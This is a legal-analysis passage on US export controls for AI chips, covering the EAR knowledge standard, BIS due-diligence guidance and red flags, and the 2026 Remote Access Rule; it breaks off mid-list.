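# Due-Diligence Duties in Export Controls on AI Chips and Model Weights, and Whether They Can Be Enforced

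## What do the controls cover, and who must obey them?

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since October 2022, the EAR have restricted the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. BIS justified the restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China was putting vast resources into modernizing its military, partly by drawing civilian industry into military work.

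A chip can change hands several times after it leaves the factory, and customers can use its computing power remotely. BIS therefore expects chip sellers, chip factories and data-center operators to find out who the user will be, which lawyers call due diligence. Whether the government can punish a company for poor due diligence depends on what the rule forbids and what state of mind the government has to prove.

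### Exports, reexports, transfers and licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three kinds of acts that fall under the rules. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as a crate of AI servers sent from California to Japan. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when the Japanese buyer sends the crate on to India. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, such as when the buyer instead sells the servers to another firm in Japan or puts them to a different use, even if they never move. Stops along the way don't change the destination, so goods that pass through Bangkok on their way to China count as an export to China.

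A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would otherwise forbid. Most trade doesn't need one. An item that is "subject to the EAR" is under BIS's jurisdiction, but it needs a license only if another part of the regulations requires one. Even then, a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions, may apply. Where no exception applies, BIS reviews license applications under a policy it has announced in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open.

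### The chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a catalogue of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers, such as servers, that contain them. Some chips and servers also belong under another ECCN, for instance because they perform encryption. BIS added entries ending in ".z" for these items when it rewrote 3A090 in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

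The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that rises with the number of operations a chip performs per second and with the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the thresholds that BIS set that year. A chip falls under paragraph 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", roughly its computing power for its size, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density figure to block a workaround in which a buyer combines many small chips to match one restricted chip. Paragraph 3A090.b catches a band of weaker chips:

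- those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Current AI chips are far above these thresholds. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips total 12 million TPP. That is about 16,000 per chip, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Such totals matter because some rules apply to "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of a group of chips.

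### Foreign-made chips and foreign companies

The EAR can apply to these chips even though many are made outside the United States and much of the trade in them is between foreign companies. The regulations cover everything in the United States and everything of United States origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, normally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few destinations.

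The foreign direct product rules extend the controls furthest. Under the version for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that BIS can control an item because it was made on a machine of American design, even if the item contains nothing American and never passes through the United States. The advanced computing version applies to shipments to any destination. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a foreign-made 3A090 chip under BIS jurisdiction remains under it after it is built into a board or a server.

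The duty thus applies to whoever holds the item. A Malaysian distributor, a Taiwanese chip factory or the owner of a data center in Brazil may need a US license for a sale even if no American takes part. Under the EAR, complying with one country's rules never excuses breaking the other's, so obeying local law is not enough. Enforcement is harder abroad. BIS officials may investigate and inspect in other countries, but under the regulations they must respect the host country's laws as far as possible.

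### Places and parent companies

The most important country list for chips is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a United States arms embargo. It contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose but Macau does not, which is why the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5" recurs in the rules.

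If controls depended only on the destination country, a Chinese company could avoid them by buying chips through a subsidiary in Frankfurt. BIS therefore also looks at where the buyer is headquartered and where its ultimate parent is. Chips for the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Shenzhen company need a license even though Germany is on no list of concern. The test can also work in a buyer's favor, since some of the newest license requirements do not apply to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided the exporter files reports. Much of the due diligence in this field consists of identifying the ultimate parent, which can be difficult, particularly if the company does not want to disclose it.

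Before November 2026, the controls restricted shipments to China and to companies headquartered there. At that time, those companies could also get around the list by renting capacity in data centers elsewhere and using the same chips remotely, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

### The sequence of rules

BIS has changed course more than once since 2022.

| Date | Step | Main effect |
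|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip controls | License requirements for advanced chips and for computers containing them; an end-use control on supercomputers in China |
| October 2023 | Revision | New thresholds in TPP and performance density; license requirements for 43 countries |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | A worldwide licensing system for chips, and a control on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) |
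| January 2025 | Foundry rule | Additional due-diligence procedures for chip factories and packagers |
| May 2025 | Announcement | BIS declares that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | New review policy | Case-by-case review for some chip sales to China |
| November 2026 | Remote Access Rule | A control on data centers that serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau; license requirements for five more countries; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule |

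The figure of 43 countries comes from Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) and covers Groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5. BIS was trying to stop Chinese buyers from routing chips through third countries.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the rule that same month. Its text stayed in the regulations, however, and as late as April 2026 the official version still contained a provision on model weights that BIS did not intend to apply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear in that period which parts of the rule still applied, because some of them had only written down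 older BIS guidance. The foundry rule, which BIS issued as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was a separate measure, and its core remains in amended form.

In January 2026, BIS loosened its review of license applications for some chips but kept the license requirement (Federal Register, 2026). The change covers Nvidia's H200 and similar or less powerful chips, with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters sending these chips from the United States to users in China can now get case-by-case review if they certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders and that an independent American laboratory will test samples before each shipment leaves. Applications to send the same chips to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company still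 face a presumption of denial.

The Remote Access Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. As an "interim final rule", it is binding from that date even though BIS accepts public comments until January 19, 2027. The five additional countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips will go to someone other than the declared buyer.

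The Remote Access Rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors", while the rule of January 2026 refers to "AI commodities". The terms differ because President Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" (the text of the order is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The new term covers the same technologies, and agencies do not have to reword earlier regulations, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported. The change of name therefore did not bring a new class of chips under control.

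### Destination controls and end-use controls

A destination control depends on the item and the country it goes to. Unless an exception applies, a company needs a license to ship 3A090 chips to a local data-center firm in Malaysia today, regardless of what it knows or believes about the firm's plans.

An end-use control depends on how an item will be used or who will use it, and it usually binds the exporter only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. If the same chips go to a German-owned data center in Germany, no destination control applies. Under the Remote Access Rule, the exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. National Law Review notes that BIS can also create the requirement directly by informing a party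 that particular items present an unacceptable risk of reaching such a use, after which the exporter can hardly claim ignorance.

Whether the EAR apply to a component can depend on what its seller knows. Under the direct-product rule for supercomputers, certain foreign-made items come under BIS jurisdiction only if there is "knowledge" that they will go into a supercomputer in China or Macau. The direct-product rule for advanced computing also requires knowledge, but this hardly limits its reach, because the seller need only know that the chip is going somewhere in the world.

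Carelessness therefore has very different consequences under the two types of control. A company that breaches a destination control is liable whether or not it took care. Under an end-use control, a company that asks no questions may learn nothing and so break no rule, unless the law treats its ignorance as a kind of knowledge.

### Four levels of fault

Lawyers grade breaches by the violator's state of mind, and a hypothetical sale can illustrate the levels. A distributor in Texas sells fifty servers with 3A090 chips to a buyer who gives an address in Dublin. The servers stop there only to be loaded onto another plane to Shanghai. Nobody has a license, so this is an unlicensed export to China.

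**Strict liability** means liability for the act alone, regardless of fault. Under a strict rule, a distributor that makes a prohibited sale has committed a violation even if it checked the buyer thoroughly and the buyer's forged papers would have fooled anyone.

**Negligence** means a failure to take reasonable care. Here the distributor suspected nothing because it never checked the buyer. A reasonable distributor would have done a ten-minute search and found that the buyer had existed for three weeks and had no building that could house a server.

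**Knowledge** concerns the facts. The sales manager has read an email with the Shanghai delivery address, so she has knowledge when she ships, even though she mistakenly believes this model needs no license. The EAR's definition also includes awareness of a high probability, so a manager who strongly suspects the shipment is going to Shanghai and avoids confirming it may count as knowing.

**Willfulness** also requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful. This time the manager knows where the servers are going, knows that the law forbids sending them there without a license, and writes "spare parts" on the customs form.

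The grades correspond loosely to two tracks of enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes BIS as bringing civil and administrative cases, and the Justice Department as bringing criminal ones where there is evidence of willful or knowing misconduct. Negligent distributors are the hard case. A destination control can apply to them regardless of their state of mind, but an end-use control that requires "knowledge" does not, on its face, cover a company that was merely careless. The government then has to show that the warning signs the company ignored amount to knowledge.

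## When does an exporter count as knowing?

Most end-use controls depend on a single definition of "knowledge", in section 772.1 of the EAR, which has been in force since 1996. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, point out that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, has contained the same "high probability" test since 1988. In that law, the test covers companies that pay bribes through a local agent and deliberately avoid learning what the agent does with the money. An exporter that sells through a distributor and never asks where the goods end up is in a similar position. Unlike the bribery law, however, the EAR's definition has no exception for a person who actually believes that the suspected fact is untrue.

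The definition applies even where a rule uses only the word "know". Chan Robles' *Title 15*, an older copy of the regulations, includes a footnote to the nuclear end-use rule that states this. The definition does not apply to the EAR's part on foreign boycotts.

### The wording of the definition

A person has "positive knowledge" of a circumstance if she knows that it exists or is substantially certain to come about. End-use controls mostly concern the future, since nobody has misused the chips yet at the time of sale. Morrison Foerster notes that the Remote Access Rule depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. If a seller ships servers in January and first learns in March that the buyer sent them on to Shanghai, it did not have knowledge in January, but it would have knowledge in April if the buyer asked it to repair them.

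The definition also covers "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur, but it gives no percentage. In its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not", which would have set the threshold just above 50 percent. BIS argued that little would change, because companies already treated a fact as highly probable once it was more likely than not. The regulations still use the old phrase, so a company can argue that a 51 percent probability is not enough.

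The probability has to concern a particular circumstance, usually a particular sale. Suppose a distributor sells chips to ten customers and believes that each has a 30 percent chance of sending them on to China. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one customer will do so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. But on the most natural reading, the distributor does not "know" that the chips from any particular sale will reach China, because 30 percent is not a high probability.

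Few people write down their suspicions, so the government has to infer awareness from conduct. The definition lets it do so from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. A company consciously disregards facts if, for example, its sales manager reads that the buyer wants the servers delivered to a warehouse beside an airport, sees what that suggests, and ships anyway. It willfully avoids facts if it arranges not to learn them, as when the manager asks the buyer to keep the final destination out of emails.

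Carlson and Huneke illustrate such inferences with *United States v. Kozeny*, a bribery case that a federal appeals court decided in 2011. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state, especially in sales of state property. He also knew of press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly, and he put shell companies between the partner and himself. None of these facts alone proved that he knew of a bribe, but together they supported the conclusion that he was aware of a high probability of one.

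The oddest part of the definition is a parenthesis that lists "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "knowledge". In ordinary American tort law, a person has reason to know a fact if he holds information from which a reasonable person would infer it, even if he never drew the inference. That test is objective, whereas awareness depends on what the person actually thought. The Commerce Department's rules for companies that receive chip-manufacturing subsidies define "knowingly" in nearly the same words as the EAR but omit these variants (*§ 231.106 Knowingly*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). The department can evidently define knowledge without "reason to know". Courts have also had to interpret that phrase.

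### Is this a negligence standard?

If the definition sets a negligence standard, poor diligence alone can breach an end-use control.

The closest doctrine to the EAR's test is willful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge in criminal law. The Supreme Court set out its elements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It then hired a lawyer to look for American patents that its product might infringe, without telling him about the copying. SEB sued over its patent and had to show that Pentalpha knew it was causing others to infringe. The Court held that willful blindness was enough. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, and the Court found that Pentalpha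 had done both.

The Court also separated willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. The table sets its distinctions beside the text of the EAR.

| Standard | What the person must have believed | Must the person have avoided the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing in particular; a reasonable person would have seen the risk | No |
| Recklessness | There was a substantial and unjustified risk | No |
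| EAR "knowledge", by awareness | There was a high probability | No; disregarding known facts is enough |
| Willful blindness under *Global-Tech* | There was a high probability | Yes, by deliberate steps |
| Positive knowledge | The fact was true, or practically certain | No |

On this reading, the EAR's test is easier to meet than the one in *Global-Tech*, because a company can have "knowledge" without taking any step to stay ignorant. The EAR's test is still harder to meet than recklessness. A seller who sees a one-in-five chance that its servers will go to a Chinese military laboratory is taking a substantial risk, but one in five is hardly a high probability.

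The first argument against calling this negligence is the wording of the definition. It requires awareness, and it refers to "conscious" disregard, "willful" avoidance and facts "known to a person". Congress has used different words when it wanted to cover carelessness. Carlson and Huneke quote the Iran Sanctions Act of 1996, under which a person acts "knowingly" if he "should have known" the relevant fact.

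In 2004, BIS proposed stating expressly that "knowledge" incorporates a "reasonable person" standard, under which a party would have known a fact if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not. BIS also proposed deleting the phrase "known to a person". Neither change is in the definition today. The proposal is further evidence that the definition has no reasonable-person test, since BIS would hardly have needed to add one if it were already there.

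The opposing argument relies on "reason to know". If the phrase means only awareness, it adds nothing to "know", and lawyers usually try to read regulations so that no phrase is redundant. The definition also states what knowledge "includes", which leaves room for forms it does not list. In its 2004 proposal, BIS described the change to "more likely than not" as a clarification of the existing standard, and said that the reasonable-person language would help the public understand the definition.

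The text better supports the awareness reading. The parenthesis comes before a definition that applies to all the variants, so where a rule uses "reason to know", the phrase naturally means "knowledge" as defined. Reading "knowledge" everywhere as "reason to know" would make the words "awareness", "conscious" and "willful" pointless. BIS's assurances in 2004 are weaker evidence, because an agency that wants to change a rule has an incentive to describe the change as small.

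In practice, the difference between being aware of something and "should have known" can shrink. A court or an official deciding what a sales manager was aware of will ask what anyone in her job would have noticed, and will doubt her if she claims to have missed it. Carlson and Huneke even call "high probability" more "elastic" than "should have known". This seems backwards as a description of the legal tests, since a person can fail to notice what he should have known. It makes more sense as a prediction about enforcement, because officials can build a case for awareness out of many small facts. Both writers advise companies on compliance, and they recommend preparing for an aggressive reading of the definition, which is safe for a client but does not settle what the definition means.

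### The "Know Your Customer" guidance

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, explains how companies should act under the knowledge standard. They should first look for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, user or destination. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who offers cash for a very expensive item that companies normally finance, a customer who turns down routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

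If a company finds no red flags in the information it receives, it may rely on what the customer has told it. BIS states that the company then has "no affirmative duty" to verify the customer's account, unless another part of the EAR expressly requires it. If there is a red flag, the company has a duty to inquire about the end use, the end user or the final country. The guidance therefore mainly requires companies to respond to red flags, and a company that receives little information may see few of them.

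BIS therefore tells companies not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would normally reach them. For instance, a firm may not have its sales staff tell customers not to mention the real destination. Employees also have to know how to handle red flags, because the law can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm. BIS wants firms to have procedures for passing such knowledge to responsible senior officials, and warns that it could treat the lack of such procedures as self-blinding.

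After the inquiry, the company reevaluates everything it has learned. In 2004, BIS gave the example of a customer who suddenly changes the delivery address. The change is suspicious, but the sale can go ahead if the seller establishes that a fire recently damaged the original building. If the company still has reasons for concern, it should either decline the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, normally in a license application. According to BIS, a company that proceeds without an explanation runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'".

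BIS describes red flags as circumstances that should cause "reasonable suspicion", but "knowledge" requires awareness of a high probability. A company can have good reason to be suspicious even when the innocent explanation is more likely. If it ships without asking, it has ignored the guidance, but to prove knowledge the government still has to show that the company was aware of a high probability.

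BIS also states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", so it cannot treat a failure to inquire as a violation merely because it departs from the guidance. It has to charge a breach of some other provision and, if that provision requires knowledge, use the ignored red flag as evidence. An exporter that relied on the sentence about "no affirmative duty" has a good argument that it followed BIS's advice, but the disclaimer prevents it from claiming that the guidance narrowed the definition of knowledge.

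In 2004, BIS proposed deleting the disclaimer and creating a "safe harbor", a guarantee against liability for companies that followed set steps. They would have had to screen the parties to the sale, resolve any red flags and report their findings to BIS before shipping. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. A company that actually knew of a problem, or hid relevant facts, would have had no protection. The current guidance still has the disclaimer and offers no safe harbor, so a company has to judge for itself when it has asked enough.

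Some later red flags read less like advice. BIS had 12 red flags in 2004 and 29 by the beginning of 2026, and in several of the new ones it tells exporters they "must" resolve the problem before proceeding. Under red flag 29, an exporter that knows a foreign party has an owner on certain restricted lists has an "affirmative duty" to determine the size of that owner's stake. BIS suspended this red flag in its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), and the suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended it. Red flag 28 concerns cloud providers that help foreign customers train AI models, and refers to the classification for model weights that the Remote Access Rule has since removed.

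Binding rules can also give the guidance force it lacks on its own. Under the Remote Access Rule, exporters who send covered items to data centers without a license must tell the recipient to follow the "Know Your Customer" guidance, according to National Law Review. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule also presumes knowledge when an exporter's data-center customer will not answer questions. For chip sales in general, BIS published more red flags in May 2025, along with checks it expects even when no red flag has appeared.

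### How BIS can put a company on notice

BIS can write to a company before the company suspects anything. BIS (2024) described the types of letter in its July 10 guidance, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* summarizes what each requires.

An "is informed" letter has the greatest legal effect. In it, BIS tells a company that it needs a license for particular items going to particular users or places, or for particular activities. The company then needs the license whatever it believes about the end use, so for that company the end-use control works much like a destination control. The government gave Nvidia such an instruction in August 2022, some weeks before BIS published the first chip rules, requiring a license to send its A100 and H100 chips to China.

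BIS sends a red-flag letter to warn a company that a customer may have illegally passed on items of the same type that the company previously sold to that customer. The letter does not itself impose a license requirement, but the recipient has to investigate and, if it cannot resolve the matter, drop the sale or apply for a license. If it ships anyway, the letter is strong evidence of conscious disregard, because the company can no longer claim it was unaware of the risk. BIS also treats the warning as an aggravating factor, which can increase the penalty.

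Two other kinds of letter work similarly. In a "supplier list" letter, BIS names a foreign party that has supplied destinations or users of concern but is not on any public list, and asks the recipient to look closely for red flags. BIS may send the letter to a company that has never dealt with that party. In a "Project Guardian" request, BIS asks a company to watch for a certain buyer or for inquiries about a certain product. A company that receives a matching order should refuse or suspend it and call the local BIS enforcement agent.

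A letter is evidence of awareness only if somebody read it. In one case, an outside source had tipped off an exporter, but BIS's charging letter did not address whether the recipient had read the message. GW Thompson Law asks whether an unread tip can establish knowledge. If knowledge requires awareness, an unread tip alone cannot establish it, though habitually leaving such messages unopened might count as willful avoidance. An exporter would find it much harder to argue that nobody read an official letter sent to a named compliance officer with proof of delivery.

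General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to deal in an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Dealing includes buying, selling, financing, servicing and using the item. In May 2025, BIS tried to put a whole industry on notice by applying this rule to advanced Chinese chips, and it named three of Huawei's AI processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, as examples.

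According to Hughes Hubbard (2025), BIS reasoned that companies had probably designed or produced these chips with American technology or software, so the foreign direct product rules would apply and there was a "high probability" that somebody had needed a BIS license during design and production. If nobody had obtained one, the chip was the product of a violation, and anyone who later used it knowing this would commit another. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes the result as a presumption that applies to Americans and foreigners everywhere. The presumption also covers other chips that meet the specifications of ECCN 3A090 if their developer or producer is located or headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or has its ultimate parent there.

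A high probability that someone needed a license does not by itself make a violation highly probable, because BIS might have granted the license. BIS presumes that it did not. A data-center operator in Brazil cannot easily check whether BIS granted a license, since it took no part in making the chip and has to rely on the supplier. Hughes Hubbard concludes that operators who want to comply would have to stop using the chips until the supplier confirms that BIS gave permission or they obtain it themselves. Crowell & Moring says that a company can in theory rebut the presumption, but expects this to be difficult in practice.

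A public warning may not make every company aware of a risk. Carlson and Huneke argued about earlier advisories that companies could hardly pretend not to appreciate risks the government had described so often. That argument is persuasive for a large cloud provider with export lawyers on staff, but less so for a small firm that buys time on a server and has never heard of General Prohibition 10. Unlike the recipient of an "is informed" letter, such a firm has not been notified individually, and the government would still have to show what the firm knew.

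### Three hard cases

A distributor in Texas receives an order for 200 AI servers from a company in Hamburg that has nine employees and writes software for dentists. The distributor's screening program checks the buyer's name against the government's lists of restricted parties and finds no match. The distributor ships the servers, and three months later the buyer sends them to China without a license, which violates the EAR. Whether the distributor is liable for acting with knowledge of that violation depends on what it was aware of when it shipped.

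The clean screening result shows only that the buyer's name is on no list. It doesn't explain why a tiny software firm needs 200 servers, a mismatch like the bakery ordering lasers. Under the guidance, the distributor had to ask the buyer about it. The distributor could reasonably have gone ahead if the buyer had produced a credible plan to rent out computing power and a lease on a building with enough electricity and cooling. If the sales staff noticed the mismatch and decided not to raise it, the government has a good argument that this was conscious disregard.

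Even then the distributor could argue in its defense that the strange order had an innocent explanation. The buyer may have been a reseller that hid its customers' names for commercial reasons, or a well-funded start-up that spent its money unwisely. The government has to show that the distributor was aware of a high probability of diversion to China, and one oddity may not be enough to prove that. The defense would be much weaker if the buyer had also given a freight forwarder as the delivery address and offered to pay in cash.

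A seller who never asks about the end use is harder to judge. For example, an online dealer might sell servers through a web page with fields for a name, an address and a credit card, but none for the end use. If no red flag appears in the orders, the general guidance imposes no duty to ask, and the dealer's ignorance does not count as knowledge. A careful dealer might have asked anyway, but failing to do so would show only negligence.

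The answer could change if the web page once had a field for the end use, some customers filled in the names of Chinese universities, and the dealer removed the field because these responses were holding up sales. That dealer would have cut off information that used to reach it in the normal course of business, which is willful avoidance under the EAR and would probably satisfy *Global-Tech* as well. The two dealers know equally little about their present customers but for different reasons, and a prosecutor can prove the reason only with old versions of the page, internal messages or a witness.

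In a large firm, the facts that point to diversion may be spread among several employees. A salesperson at a server maker knows that a Singapore customer wants technical support in Chinese, at hours that suit Beijing. Neither request is unusual, since Singapore has many Chinese speakers and shares Beijing's time zone. An accountant knows that a company in Shenzhen is paying, but many firms pay through affiliates, and she does not know what the customer bought. Anyone who knew both facts, and that the shipping file lists a warehouse as the final address, would strongly suspect diversion, but nobody at the firm knows all three.

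The EAR defines "person" to include any firm in BIS's list of defined terms, so the "facts known to a person" can be facts known to a company. But the definition of knowledge does not explain how a company comes to know something. When BIS charged a company called Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports, Export Law Blog pointed out that neither the definition nor the section on violations settles whether every employee's knowledge counts as the firm's. BIS says in the guidance that an employee's knowledge "can be" imputed to the firm. Imputing it would make the firm aware of each of the three facts, but not necessarily of what they meant together.

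Courts have disagreed about whether to treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court accepted that a bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. Another appeals court rejected that approach in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, because it could make a company liable for something close to negligence when no employee had a guilty state of mind. The EAR's emphasis on awareness fits the later decision better.

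BIS could also rely on its warning that a firm without procedures for bringing information to senior officials may be blinding itself. This amounts to willful avoidance only if someone chose or kept the arrangement in order not to find out. A compliance director makes that choice if she rejects a proposal to link the sales and payment records and writes that she would rather not know what it would reveal. If the records are separate only because the firm bought two incompatible software systems ten years ago, the firm may have been careless, but it is difficult to call its ignorance willful.

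## What must a chip seller check about its buyer?

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance is for all exporters. Chip sellers also have their own guidance, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which BIS issued on May 13, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. It contains eleven red flags, seven recommended checks and a list of information to request from customers. Hardly any of it is binding by itself, but a seller that ignores it may give the government evidence of knowledge.

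### The May 2025 list

In the table below, "recommended" marks a step a seller can skip without breaking a rule. "Evidence" marks a warning sign. If the seller noticed it and shipped without getting an explanation, the government can infer knowledge.

| Item | Legal weight |
|---|---|
| Red flag: the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or has received significantly more since | Evidence, but weak on its own |
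| Red flag: the customer gives only a home address, for an order too large for personal use | Evidence |
| Red flag: the customer or the delivery company has little or no online presence, or its English and non-English websites differ suspiciously | Evidence |
| Red flag: the seller doesn't know the final delivery or installation address | Evidence |
| Red flag: the seller can't establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Evidence; if the answer is a D:5 country or Macau, the sale needs a license |
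| Red flag: the recipient is a bank, mail center, freight forwarder or other firm with no obvious use for many AI chips | Evidence |
| Red flag: the customer has the same address as a party on a government restricted list, or a similar one | Evidence |
| Red flag: the end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Evidence |
| Red flag: the purchaser's address is in a country where chips need a license | License is binding if the chips are going there; otherwise evidence |
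| Red flag: the data center does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers | Evidence |
| Red flag: a cloud provider does not or cannot affirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China | Evidence; since November 2026, a binding rule also covers data centers' customers |
| Check the customer's incorporation date, ownership and line of business | Recommended |
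| Tell customers in advance which destinations need a license | Recommended; the Remote Access Rule requires a separate notice |
| Obtain a certification of the end user and end use | Recommended |
| Obtain a written attestation from the data center, ideally backed by a site visit or an independent auditor | Recommended |
| Find out whether the data center can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers | Recommended |

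The two red flags about October 2022, when the chip controls began, together apply to most buyers. Demand for AI chips has grown so much since then that only an old customer with flat orders would raise neither. The date makes sense because a Chinese buyer didn't need a front company before the controls existed. But a red flag that most honest buyers also raise can't on its own show a high probability that a particular buyer is dishonest. It becomes useful when combined with other facts, such as an unknown owner.

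The wording of the two red flags about data centers and cloud providers has a larger effect. Under the general guidance, a seller who sees no red flag has no duty to ask questions. But each of these two arises if the customer "does not or cannot" affirm something, and a customer that nobody asked has not affirmed anything. On a literal reading of the 2025 list, then, a company that sells to data centers can't avoid the red flag by not asking. The seller could still argue that guidance isn't law and that not asking doesn't prove awareness, but that would be an uncomfortable argument to make to an investigator who can point to the list.

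BIS chose 10 megawatts as the size at which a data center merits "additional scrutiny" because a data center that large could give customers access to enough chips to train AI models. If a server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, 10 megawatts would run roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, ignoring the power needed for cooling. At 16,000 TPP per chip, those chips would total 128 million TPP, more than ten times the 12 million at which the Remote Access Rule now requires a license for serving Chinese companies. A data center a tenth of that size could therefore cross the new threshold if it rented most of its chips to Chinese companies. A seller that still asks questions only about data centers of 10 megawatts or more will miss such sites.

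BIS aimed its recommended checks at new customers and at cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, a list of mostly American allies. In the suggested certification, the customer names everyone involved in the deal and promises not to pass the chips on for weapons of mass destruction or to foreign military intelligence. BIS also suggests asking for the delivery and installation addresses, the headquarters of the customer and the end user, and, from new customers, a copy of the business license. Sellers that already use their own forms may keep them. However, BIS warns that a customer's unwillingness to attest to something may be a red flag, so a seller that uses the form has to address any items the customer leaves blank.

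Lawyers disagreed about how much that day's documents changed. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says they are not regulations but "establish new standards" for knowledge and due diligence. Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused* goes further and argues that they "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters. This is too strong for the diversion list, which contains no facts about any particular buyer. But the list does make it harder for a seller who knew that the buyer's address was a law office to claim it saw no warning in that. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* concludes more modestly that the documents are not official rules but that BIS will scrutinize all deals in advanced chips, wherever they occur.

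### Training models for companies in embargoed countries

A seller may know exactly who its buyer is and still not know whose AI models the chips will train. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not itself subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. In a policy statement that accompanied the diversion list, BIS (2025) approached the problem through the hardware and the people instead. It named three activities that may need a license:

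- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the recipient will use them to train AI models for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau;
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, which includes a change of end use, with the same knowledge;
- giving "support", or performing any contract, service or employment, as a "U.S. person" who knows that the work will serve or may assist such training.

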